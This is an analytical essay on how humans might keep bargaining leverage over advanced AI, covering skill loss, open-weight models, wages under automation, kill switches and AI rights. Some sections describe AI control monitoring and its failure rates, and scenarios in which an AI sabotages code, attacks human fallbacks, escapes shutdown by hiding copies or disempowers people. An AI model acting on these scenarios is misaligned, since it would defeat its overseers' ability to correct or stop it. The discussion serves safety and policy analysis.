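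Those participants were not doctors, but experience doesn't solve the problem either. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes a study by the strategy professor Felipe Csaszar. His team asked AI models, 346 managers and three trained investors to rank 30 projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, so nobody could know the results. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the money the projects went on to raise, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The correlations for humans ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Teams of people and AI did no better than the best model, and Csaszar said that including a human decreases performance.

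These experiments tested particular ways of working together, usually with little training, and better ones may exist. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, argue that AI research focuses too much on replacing workers and too little on making teams of people and models more capable. People can also contribute things that accuracy scores don't measure, such as authority to approve a decision or knowledge of what the people affected want. For judgment alone, though, the evidence suggests that people are adding less and less to AI's performance, even as they gain more and more from using it.

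### Tools that someone else can withdraw

Comparing AI with people who use AI assumes that the AI will keep working for them. This is a safe assumption for a tool like a hammer, but in a dispute with the AI itself, or with the company that runs it, the other side can withdraw the tool. What people can do with the AI's help therefore counts towards the total V but not towards their fallback d_H.

The difference is large when the AI has most of the bargaining weight. In the earlier example, where V = 100, d_H = 20, d_A = 50 and p = 0.9, people get 23. A rented tool that adds 30 to the total but nothing to the fallback raises their share by only 3. A less capable tool that they run themselves might add 20 to the total and 15 to the fallback, and would raise their share by 15.5. With equal weights, the gains from the two tools are much closer, at 15 and 17.5.

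Companies already cut off one another's access to AI tools. In June 2025 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models with less than a week's notice. Windsurf sold AI software to programmers, and OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, was reportedly about to buy it. The loss didn't ruin Windsurf, because it could offer its customers a discounted Google model instead.

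Rival suppliers therefore protect people if any one of them stops providing service. The protection is weaker if there are few suppliers, and it disappears if they all stop at the same time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the four highest-scoring models on a widely used index in September 2026 were all closed, so people could use them only through their owners or the owners' partners. A government order, a shared security failure or an agreement among the AI systems themselves could cut off access to several models at once.

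### Skills that fade

A tool can also weaken people's fallback by making them worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to point out possible growths. When experienced doctors examined patients without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of them in the three months before the tool was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after.

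The drop is large for such a short time, but the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. The clinics also performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors' tiredness might explain part of the drop.

Randomised experiments support the concern, although they mostly test learning rather than the loss of an existing skill. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse in an exam they took without help. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores even more and did not significantly lower exam scores. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library.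 Those with an AI assistant did not work significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Engineers who asked the assistant to explain things learned more than those who let it write the code.

Suppose the rented tool in the example also lowers people's fallback by 5, because they forget how to manage without it. At p = 0.9 they end up with 21.5, less than the 23 they had before they adopted it, even though total output has risen by 30. At that value of p, the tool leaves them worse off if their fallback falls by more than a ninth of what the tool adds to total output. With equal weights they would still gain 12.5.

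No individual user has much reason to prevent this loss of skill. A hospital that makes its doctors practise without AI alone bears the slower or less accurate work, while everyone benefits from having doctors who can manage without it. Regular unaided practice would be cheaper than relearning a skill after the last people who had it retire, but someone would have to require it or pay for it.

### Models people can run themselves

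Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. The publisher can stop releasing new versions but can't take back copies already downloaded. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, with no signal. In hold-up theory, that is a general investment.

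Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, and researchers usually express the gap as a delay. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, had found an average delay of four months since the start of the year.

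These figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison, put the delay at 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case open models are further behind the strongest AI in existence.

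How much the delay matters depends on the job. A hospital that lost access to the best closed model could switch to one as good as last summer's, which is much better than having no AI. In a direct contest, such as attacking and defending a computer network, a few months could decide the result. Mozilla estimates that a delay of 4.4 months lets closed models handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can, because closed models double the length of task they can handle every 5.5 months. If they doubled it every two months, the same delay would let them handle tasks 4.6 times as long.

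To run the model, people would need its weights and also servers, electricity and replacement chips that the other side didn't control. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so storing it at one byte per parameter takes more than a terabyte of fast memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. They would also find it hard to build a successor, because none of the sixteen major open releases that Mozilla examined included enough information about its training data to meet the standard definition of open source AI. A Swiss public consortium has published the weights, data and training code of its own model, which shows that full independence is possible at a lower level of capability.

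Future releases are not guaranteed either. Companies could decide that giving away their best models costs too much, and governments could forbid it because criminals can use the models too. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in 2026 and declined to impose one. If releases stopped, people could keep using the models they already had to run clinics and factories, but those models would soon be of little use against newer AI.

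### Loyal AI as a counterweight

A downloaded model strengthens the human side only if it acts for people when human interests conflict with those of other AI. A model that did so reliably could offset many human weaknesses. It could negotiate at machine speed, which would lower p. It could also defend power stations against attack and keep hospitals running after a break, which would raise d_H.

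This plan assumes that people can make some AI loyal and can tell that they have succeeded. If the methods were easy to apply and worked on every system, developers could use them on the most capable AI too, and only careless or hostile developers would produce an AI worth worrying about. If the methods didn't work at all, there would be no loyal AI to serve as a counterweight. Loyal AI is therefore most useful as a counterweight if the methods work only on weaker systems, or if some developers use them and others don't.

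In the first of those cases, a weaker loyal AI has to restrain a stronger one. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues tested a way to do this in *AI Control* (2023). They supposed that GPT-4 might be trying to slip hidden flaws into computer programs. The weaker GPT-3.5, which they assumed was trustworthy, rated each program for suspicion, and people inspected a few of the most suspicious. This made sabotage much harder to get away with, and it is the kind of control without alignment that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

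The method becomes less reliable as the gap in strength between the overseer and its opponent widens. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) uses games to estimate how often a weaker overseer would succeed against a stronger opponent. It measures the gap with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher scores about 91% of the available points. At a gap of 400, the overseer's estimated success rate was 52% in debates, 10% in spotting a hidden flaw in code and 9% in war games. A loyal AI with more computing power, more copies or control of the buildings might do better than these games suggest.

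Ten monitors based on one model may all miss the same problems, in which case the extra copies would not help. A monitor trained the same way as the AI it watches might also have that AI's goals. Monitors from separate developers would be safer, although many developers train their models on the same data and copy each other's methods.

Loyalty to one person or company is also different from loyalty to people in general. An AI that faithfully serves its owner strengthens the owner's position against other AI, but also against everyone else. Most people would benefit only if they had AI of their own or some power over whoever controls it.

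Loyal AI would also make the human fallback depend less on human skill. If it could run farms, hospitals and power grids, people could forget how to run them and still have a high d_H, as long as the AI stayed loyal. If it stopped being loyal, they would lose both the tool and the fallback. The skills most worth preserving would then be those needed to test the AI, notice when it had changed and keep essential services going while replacing it.

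## Will AI keep needing anything that humans can learn to supply?

Being able to manage without AI limits what people can lose in a bargain with it. They could also gain by supplying something that an AI would give up resources to keep. People now supply many such things, since they build the data centers, run the chip factories and repair the power lines. AI may need fewer of these as it improves. People can learn new skills, but economists disagree about whether there will always be another useful one to learn.

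### Comparative advantage

People often earn a living from work that someone else could do better. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) argues that people could still earn a living this way even if AI surpassed them at every task. Computing power is limited, so using it for one job means giving up another. Economists call the best alternative given up the opportunity cost. A worker has a comparative advantage in a job if they can do it at a lower opportunity cost than others, even if they do it less well.

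In an example from Smith's 2026 repost of the essay, a gigaflop of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 in the same appointment. Suppose an hour of her engineering would be worth $50.

| | Medicine | Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| AI, per gigaflop | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Human doctor, per hour | $200 | $50 |

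If the AI sees the patient and the doctor does engineering, they produce $1,050 between them. If they swap, they produce $2,200. The AI is five times as good at medicine, but it gives up $2 of engineering for each dollar of medicine it produces, while the doctor gives up only 25 cents.

Smith concludes that people might keep many of their present jobs indefinitely and earn more as AI makes society richer. He doesn't think cheaper computing would change this, because a richer society would have more valuable uses for AI, which would raise the opportunity cost of using it for anything else.

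The argument requires a limit that applies to AI but not to people, such as computing power. Energy doesn't qualify, because people need it too. If the owners of AI could easily turn energy into more computing power, they might bid up its price until other people couldn't afford fuel or food. Smith compares this to the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and households sometimes run short. He doubts that energy will be the only constraint, since the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years while energy prices have changed little. He also expects governments to intervene if people are at risk, and the repost recommends limits on the energy and land that data centers can use. If governments did intervene, people's livelihoods would depend on political power as well as comparative advantage.

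*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* objects that comparative advantage does not determine wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains. The doctor in the example has useful work, but her pay depends on the cost of replacing her.

### New tasks and physical work

In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model an economy in which technology automates old tasks but also creates new ones for people. Mohseni accepts that if new tasks keep appearing, AI may always depend on people. Some historical evidence supports this. Smith points out that nobody worked in digital media marketing in 1950, and that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation.

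Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, doubt that new jobs involve fundamentally new work. They divide jobs into very small steps and argue that innovation only recombines existing steps. For example, prompt engineering (writing instructions for AI models) consists of deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. People did all of these things before the job existed. An AI that could already do every step could therefore take over a new job as soon as someone invented it.

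People could try to stay ahead by learning to do more complex work, perhaps with help from AI or augmentation. In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Nottingham initially hoped to defend this idea but came to doubt it, because high human wages give companies a reason to automate the work.

People may be needed for physical work longer than for office work. Korinek and Suh cite the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that seeing and moving feel easy to people but take a great deal of computation. Mohseni names two developments that would end AI's dependence on people: AI that can do all human work, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. Those robots would have to mine metals, make chips, maintain power stations and build more robots. If people still did one essential step out of a hundred, the AI could not keep producing for long without them. Its independence,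 θ, might therefore stay low for years and then rise suddenly when robots learned the last step.

Construction work can make AI less dependent on the people who do it. Builders can bargain hard while a data center is unfinished, but the finished center keeps running after they leave and adds to what AI can do without them.

### When AI can do every job

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing a machine would need to do them, and assume that machines take over the least demanding tasks first. They also assume that the economy needs every kind of task, and that more of one is a poor substitute for another. Early automation therefore tends to raise wages, because it makes some things plentiful while the tasks that only people can do remain scarce. Later automation crowds workers into fewer tasks. Once those tasks have more workers than they need, the surplus workers have to compete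 with machines, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work. This can happen while there are still tasks that AI cannot do.

The paper simulates four scenarios.

| Scenario | Tasks left for people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Grow by about 2% a year |
| Full automation in 20 years | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
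| Full automation in 5 years | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation, then slower progress | A long tail of difficult tasks | Collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

Under Korinek and Suh's assumptions, wages collapse to a little over a third of their starting level, even though output later grows by 18% a year in the 20-year scenario. The outcome depends partly on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. They consider a limit plausible because the brain's computing capacity is finite.

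Without a limit, wages still depend on how fast automation moves relative to investment in new machines. With the same settings, wages keep growing in the long run only if AI takes over less than 18% of the remaining human tasks each year. Scarce natural resources make the outlook worse. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as minerals, that receives a tenth of all income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labor is no longer scarce after 25 years. This result supports Smith's concern about energy and land, and it holds even if AI can't do everything.

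*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do any job with enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Some work, such as producing energy and food, is a bottleneck, meaning the economy can't keep growing without more of it. The economy can grow without more supplementary work, which perhaps includes crafts and hospitality.

Restrepo finds that AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, and that comparative advantage does not reserve any of it exclusively for people. If only people did some of this work, they would hold back growth everywhere else, and an extra unit of their work would become valuable enough to justify using computing power to produce it. People could still do bottleneck work alongside AI, and they might keep some supplementary work to themselves.

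In either case, a worker can't earn more than it would cost to replace them with computing power. In Smith's example, the human doctor does a fifth as much as a gigaflop of AI, so replacing her for an hour takes a fifth of a gigaflop. If a gigaflop can earn $2,000 elsewhere, replacing her costs $400, and nobody will do it if she charges $200. But if computing power becomes so plentiful that an extra gigaflop earns only $500 anywhere, replacing her costs $100, and she can't charge more than that.

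Smith would reply that the value of computing power rises without limit as society gets richer, but in Restrepo's basic model it settles at a fixed level above zero. Smith's claim has more support in an extended version where AI also does scientific research, because improving technology makes all computing power more valuable, which raises the limit on wages. Korinek and Suh also find that automated research can make wages grow again after a collapse. But in both versions of Restrepo's model, workers' share of total income approaches zero, because computing power keeps growing and the human workforce doesn't.

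Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Like the farms and hospitals in the earlier examples, this zone is a fallback, and the argument assumes that people can use it. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for other scarce resources. Even then, he says, wages and land rents together would be higher than before, and people own the land. That helps landowners, as long as the AI respects their ownership, but not people who have only their labor to sell.

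### Why a wage is not leverage

People can earn a wage and still have little leverage, because leverage depends on what the other side would lose if they stopped working. In Restrepo's long-run economy, total output is the value of what computing power produces plus the value of what people produce. Suppose computing power produces 900 and people produce 100, and that people earn the full 100. If everyone stops working, output falls to 900, but the owners of the computing power also save 100 in wages, so they lose nothing. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that after full automation "we would not be missed."

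In the same example, the AI could produce nine tenths of its output alone, so θ is 0.9. If computing power grows until the AI could produce 9,900 alone, θ rises to 0.99. People still earn 100, but the largest share of resources that the AI would give up to keep them working falls from a tenth to a hundredth.

Even the wage of 100 depends on employers competing for workers. Suppose the AI bargains as a single party with a weight of p = 0.9, and people have a fallback of 20. Agreement adds 80 to what the two sides could get separately, and people receive their 20 plus a tenth of that gain, or 28. With equal weights they would get 60.

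Workers can also have a great deal of leverage as a group even when their wages are low. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can collapse while people still do some essential tasks, because there are more workers than those tasks require and each one is easy to replace. If all of them stopped at once, production would stop too.

People may keep this collective leverage for some time. Restrepo puts the capacity of all the world's computers at 10^21 operations per second, based on an estimate from early 2023, and that of one human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. Eight billion brains would then have at least 80,000 times the computers' capacity. But this comparison may greatly overstate how much computing power it would take to replace people. Korinek and Suh note that a computer can do a sum in one operation, while a brain probably needs the equivalent of billions.

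Some jobs might survive because customers prefer a person. According to Mohseni, OpenAI head Sam Altman thinks people's care for one another gives them a lasting advantage. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, that society could reserve for people even if machines could do them. Reserving enough work for people could keep wages growing indefinitely, but in their simulation the economy eventually gives up almost all of its potential output. An AI with its own goals would have no use for a human priest. When people pay each other for such services, they redistribute the human share but give the AI no reason to increase it.

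A worker can keep a comparative advantage and still lose a livelihood, as horses did. According to Mohseni, the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Smith explains that pulling things was still what horses did best, but the city land and human effort needed to keep them had become more valuable in other uses. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that people still keep some horses, largely for entertainment, and that no economic law guarantees enough jobs for everyone who wants one or pay above any given level.

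Unlike horses, people can own land, vote and retrain. Someone whose wage no longer covers their food can live on rents, dividends or public support. But these protections come from property and politics, so they last only if the AI and its owners respect them, by choice or because they have to.

Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, disputes the argument that because we don't trade with ants, a far more capable AI would not trade with us. She says ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning inside pipes or looking for leaks in walls. She guesses that a colony of a million ants could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for $5 of food a day, while human cleaners cost about $35 an hour. People don't hire ants because they can't tell ants what to do or promise to pay them. AI can communicate with people, so it would not face this obstacle to trade.

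Grace's argument makes trade with AI more plausible, but it doesn't imply good terms. She accepts that AI may eventually be able to do everything people can, whereas ants can do many things that people can't. We might then be less useful to AI than ants could be to us. Ants could also offer to leave a house in exchange for a plate of honey, and people might similarly offer to get out of the AI's way. But the AI would then be trading to avoid a nuisance, and it would offer less as removing people became easier.

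Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of the case for trading with ants. The price in Grace's example fits that reading. She starts with the roughly $3 it costs to feed the colony and adds a little to attract the ants away from foraging, which brings the price to $5. That price therefore reflects what the ants could get by foraging, and the people who want a clean floor keep the rest of the value. If one colony asked for $30, those people could hire another.

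### Which people would AI pay?

If several identical groups can each supply an input that the AI needs, they undercut one another until the group that makes the deal gets only its disagreement payoff, which is what it would have received without a deal. Mohseni shows that if the groups have different disagreement payoffs, the group that makes the deal gets at most the second-lowest of them.

The result assumes that one group can meet the AI's whole need. Suppose a data center needs 100 technicians. If exactly 100 people have the right skills, the AI can't replace any of them, and each can ask for high pay. If 120 people have the skills, the 20 left without work will offer to work for less, and pay will fall towards what technicians could earn elsewhere.

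The human ability to learn can weaken the bargaining position of the people who use it. High pay for technicians encourages others to train, and the easier the job is to learn, the sooner there are too many technicians. If humanity bargained as one party, it would be useful to have many people able to supply whatever the AI needed. But when people compete, a skill gives lasting leverage only if few can acquire it or if its holders agree not to undercut one another.

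Mohseni computes an example in which an elite of 5% of the population has leverage over the AI because it controls an input the AI depends on, such as computing and its supply chain. The AI has half of the bargaining weight, the elite has 0.35 and everyone else has 0.15. If bargaining failed, the elite would lose a fifth of its pre-AI payoff and everyone else would lose four fifths. Resources in human hands are ten times as productive as before AI.

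The elite stays better off than before until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about people at all. This is partly because the elite is small. At this level of productivity, 5% of the population needs only 0.5% of all resources to live as well as before, not counting what it uses to supply the input. Everyone else needs the AI to care about them at much lower values of θ. On a scale from 0 to 1, the alignment they need is already 0.81 when θ is 0.5 and reaches 0.96 when θ is 0.9.

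Mohseni attributes this gap to the assumptions about bargaining weight and losses. If the rest of the population had the elite's weight and stood to lose only a fifth, it would need no alignment at θ = 0.5. Competition among suppliers is one reason to expect ordinary people to have less weight, but the size of the gap reflects numbers that Mohseni chose. The example also suggests that people outside the elite could respond by protecting their own fallback and avoiding separate bargaining.

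Augmentation might keep wages high for only a minority of workers, and perhaps only for a while. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers differ in the most complex task they can do. As AI advances, a shrinking fraction of them can still do something it can't, and their wages may rise without limit while everyone else is paid what it would cost to use a machine instead. If augmentation determined who could do the hardest tasks, augmented workers would be the last ones AI couldn't replace, though their high wages would give companies a strong reason to automate their work. In Restrepo's model, a worker with an essential skill that AI lacks can earn a large premium, but only until AI can do the last of that worker's tasks.

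People who are no longer needed may lose more than their wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labor and thought. As AI takes over that work, they lose this reason to serve people. This could happen without any AI seizing power, if each institution relied on people a little less each year.

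Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) makes a related argument, and its title alludes to the "resource curse" of oil-rich countries. Mohseni cites evidence that governments that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. A government or company that earned its income from AI might similarly have less reason to educate people, keep them healthy or listen to them. Most people's position would then depend on whether the owners of AI cared about them, even if the AI did exactly what its owners wanted.

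The resource curse is only a tendency. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, with institutions it had built before the oil money arrived. If AI has a similar effect, people may best protect themselves by establishing rights and shared ownership while governments and companies still need their work.

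## Can institutions give humans threats that an AI would believe?

People will keep the rights they win while AI still needs them only if they can credibly threaten the AI, or the company that controls it, with a serious loss for violating those rights. For the threat to be believable, people need the means to carry it out and must prefer doing so to giving in. The AI must also be unable to disarm them first, and it must expect them to hold back if it complies, because otherwise it gains nothing by complying.

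### When refusing is worse than giving in

In the running example, an AI with nine tenths of the bargaining weight leaves people with 23 of the 100, and they could get 20 on their own. Suppose they demand 35 and threaten to end cooperation if they don't get it, and the AI repeats its offer of 23. People would rather accept 23 than leave with 20, and an AI that knows this will ignore the threat.

If humans had first built farms, hospitals and power stations that work without AI, they might be able to leave with 30. They would then reject 23, and the AI would have to offer more. The bargaining formula gives them 32. They still can't get 35 by threatening to leave, since they would rather take 32 than 30. A better fallback makes the threat credible only against offers that are worse than the fallback.

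The AI would also have a reason to attack the new fallback. It gets 77 if people can leave with 20 and 68 if they can leave with 30, so it would give up as much as 9 to wreck the farms and power stations before the talks began. People could protect them by spreading them out, guarding them and keeping spares, until the AI had to give up more than 9 to wreck them.

Economic dependence on AI, by contrast, makes human threats harder to believe. A hospital that replaces its staff with AI may save money now but lose the ability to refuse the AI's terms later. If the human fallback fell from 20 to 10, a threat to walk away from any offer above 10 would not be credible. Like the rented tool in the earlier example, such dependence can also shrink the human share even while total output grows.

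Making the AI equally dependent on people doesn't help them much. If both sides' fallbacks fall by 10 and the total stays the same, the human share falls by 8. With equal bargaining weights, the human share would not change.

### Deterring a stronger opponent

Nuclear weapons are the best-known example of how a weak party can deter a strong one. France could not have defeated the Soviet Union, but it aimed to be able to do more damage than conquering France was worth. The weapons have to survive a surprise attack, which is why nuclear powers put missiles on submarines. The threat to use them is also easier to believe if the country would have little left to lose by the time it carried out the threat.

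Salib and Goldstein apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. It may be impossible to build a switch that reliably shuts down every copy of a dangerous AI, but they argue that a switch that worked only some of the time could still deter an attack. In the running example, suppose an AI that attacks gets all 100 if the switch fails and nothing if it works. The AI gets 77 by keeping the peace, so it attacks only if the switch has less than a 23% chance of working. If people were receiving 35, leaving the AI 65, the switch would need at least a 35% chance of working. A risk-averse AI would hold back even if the switch were less likely to work than that.

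Salib and Goldstein also suggest a "dead hand", a system that would cripple production of the most advanced AI chips if an AI seized power. The name comes from a Soviet system for launching nuclear missiles automatically. They expect the AI to lose far more than people would, because most ordinary computing runs on other hardware. An automatic system doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to carry out the threat, but a false alarm could set it off.

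These threats can deter an attack, but they are much less useful for getting better terms. A government facing destruction might well retaliate, but it would not wreck the world's chip factories because an AI had offered 23 instead of 35. If an AI outbid people for land and energy a little at a time, retaliation might never be their better choice.

AI is also harder to deter than a nuclear rival. An AI might keep copies of itself where people couldn't reach them, whereas a country can't move its cities. Mohseni's model also implies that the damage people could do would have to grow with the AI's output to remain an equally serious threat.

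### Chips and electricity

Mohseni advises people to preserve their ability to harm AI's interests, since this will be their only leverage once AI can manage without them. Electricity and chips are obvious places to start, because every AI system needs both.

Cutting off a data center's electricity takes effect at once. Power companies can do it for an hour or a day, so carrying out the threat harms people much less than a permanent cutoff would. They can also restore power as soon as the AI does what people ask, which gives it a reason to comply. But the AI's side can remove the threat in advance by building its own generators.

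Advanced chips are much harder to make than electricity, so a cut in their supply would be harder for the AI to prepare for. But it would take longer to affect the AI, because the chips already in data centers would keep working. A cut would restrain an AI that needed to expand or to replace worn-out equipment, but not one that could achieve its aims with what it had.

Even a well-aimed threat gains people little against an AI with nine tenths of the bargaining weight. If wrecking chip production would cut the AI's fallback from 50 to 5 and people's from 20 to 16, threatening to do it would raise the human share only from 23 to 23.9. Carrying it out would leave people with 16, when they could have had 23 by giving in, so the AI would believe the threat only if people had bound themselves in advance to follow through.

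Whoever controls the chips or the electricity would hold the leverage. Mohseni therefore advises treating control of computing as a question of who benefits as well as one of safety. If one government or a few companies could switch AI off, everyone else would depend on how they chose to use that ability.

### Holding a coalition together

Most other threats need many people to act together, because an AI that can replace one supplier with another loses little when one refuses. In the running example, a united humanity gets 3 more than its fallback, or 0.3 for each of ten equal groups. If any one group could supply everything the AI needs, the AI could offer that group almost 3 to leave the coalition and still do better than by dealing with all ten. To prevent this, the coalition would have to punish defectors by about 2.7 or make sure that no group could meet the AI's needs alone.

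Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, model why people who share a threat often fail to unite. The conflict they model is between two movements of people, not between people and an AI. One movement wants to deploy AI without limits, and the other wants AI to assist workers instead of replacing them. Each side divides its total strength equally among its parts, which fight one battle at a time. The stronger part is more likely to win, and the front moves after each battle until one side has lost everything.

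Park and Tegmark's formula gives a united movement a 60% chance of winning against an opponent that is four times as strong but split into ten parts. Splitting the movement in two reduces its chance to 39%, and splitting it into five reduces it to about 0.1%. They prove that complete unity is always best against a strong enough opponent.

Much of that 60% comes from the opponent's divisions. Against a single opponent four times as strong, a united movement would win only 20% of the time. Copies of one AI model might coordinate much better than rival companies do, so people's odds against an AI with its own goals could be closer to 20%.

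Uniting requires sacrifices from members whether or not they win. Suppose victory would be worth 1 a year to each member, forever, and uniting two halves raises the chance of winning by 21 percentage points. A member who discounts the future at 5% a year would give up as much as 4.2 for that improvement, while one who discounts it at 50% would give up only 0.3. Members may also refuse because they underestimate the threat or think resistance is futile. Park and Tegmark describe how some digital artists dismissed AI images as overhyped in 2022 and decided to wait, and how many artists lost income to much better image models within a year.

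The Microsoft economist Glen Weyl is more hopeful about collective action. In the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he says superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, because corporations, democracies, religions and cultures can do things that no individual can. For example, Japanese manufacturers gave assembly workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process, which helped them improve their own part of it.

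Weyl's idea of common knowledge applies directly to threats. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", everyone can see that the emperor is naked, but they don't know that everyone else sees it too until a child laughs. Similarly, workers considering a strike need to know that their coworkers are willing to join, and that their coworkers know they are willing too. Weyl thinks social media has weakened common knowledge by favoring divisive voices. He points to Polis, a tool used in Taiwan that shows people where opposing groups agree.

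A coalition that shared information this well would be harder to divide. But institutions that are more capable than any individual may still fall short of a far more capable AI, especially if they act slowly. AI systems can also form their own organisations or work inside human ones, so they would benefit from collective intelligence too.

### Contracts instead of punishments

The threat of punishment can influence an AI only if obeying would spare it the punishment. Salib and Goldstein doubt that ordinary criminal law could deter a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with human goals, in this way. People would want to switch it off or retrain it however well it behaved, so the threat of a penalty for harming people would add nothing to what it already expected.

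They describe the situation as a game in which each side can attack or ignore the other. A human attack includes switching the AI off, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI attack is anything that would permanently disempower people.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans ignore AI | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

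The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. If the other side attacks, fighting back brings 1,000 instead of nothing. If the other side does not attack, a surprise attack brings 5,000 instead of 3,000. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

Only the order of the payoffs matters, and it reflects the assumptions that a winner can take the loser's resources, that war destroys some of them, and that attacking is better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs are possible. If peace were worth more than a surprise attack, each side would attack only out of fear that the other was about to.

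Salib and Goldstein find two faults with promising not to switch the AI off. In one version of the game, people make the AI work for them but give it a legal right not to be shut down. The AI gets 1,500 by obeying, and people get 3,500. Whatever the AI gains from the promise, people lose, so it has reason to doubt that they will keep it. The arrangement also depends on the exact payoffs. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement to ignoring the AI. If there is only 3,999 to share instead of 5,000, no division satisfies both.

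Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. People could then offer an AI computing time in return for a new vaccine, for example, and a court could enforce the deal against either side. No court could enforce a general agreement not to attack, because a successful attacker might destroy the courts. Small trades don't have this problem. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, each will have earned 5,001 after 1,667 trades, slightly more than a surprise attack would have brought.

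The other two rights support the contracts. Without property rights, a government could confiscate whatever the AI earned. Without the right to sue, people could threaten to destroy the AI unless it accepted their terms.

Trade reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because both sides will still attack if each expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think trade is the more likely outcome because its gains are so much larger. They recommend granting the rights early to show that people mean to cooperate.

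Patience matters more than they allow. They say that if the parties valued later gains less, it would generally just take more trades to outweigh an attack. But if each trade is worth 3 and the parties discount the future at a constant rate, even an endless series of trades has a limited present value. That value exceeds 5,000 only if the parties value the next trade at more than 99.94% of the present one. They could discount the future by about 20% a year if they traded daily, but by only about 0.06% if they traded once a year. The condition would be easier to meet if the gains grew over time, and harder if the AI expected to stop needing people soon.

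Evidence from human conflicts gives the proposal some support. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less violence between the two groups today. In another study, Israelis randomly given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies could gain from dealing with each other, which may not remain true of people and AI. A peaceful relationship can also have poor terms, because people who depend on it too much to fight are also unwilling to leave it.

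### Rights, human skills and the enforcer

Property and contracts could make an AI rich enough to become dangerous. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. An AI could not buy weapons or invest in political influence, and it could improve its own abilities only under human oversight. It might also have to report how it used its computing power. They would deny it a right to copy itself freely or keep its activities private. An AI with property and profitable contracts would have a reason to obey, because courts could punish it by taking some of them away.

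Salib and Goldstein also suggest maintaining the balance by increasing human capabilities. People could improve their defenses as AI became more powerful, so that attacking them would still take substantial resources. They could also learn skills that complemented the AI's own, using market prices to see which ones were in demand. An AI might even pay for brain implants that made people more useful to it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that people can retrain only so quickly, and that AI could make a skill obsolete in years instead of decades.

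An AI that paid for human learning would choose what people learned. It would gain from skills that made people more productive partners, but not from skills that helped them manage without it. People would have to pay to learn those independent skills themselves, and the AI might prefer that they not learn them.

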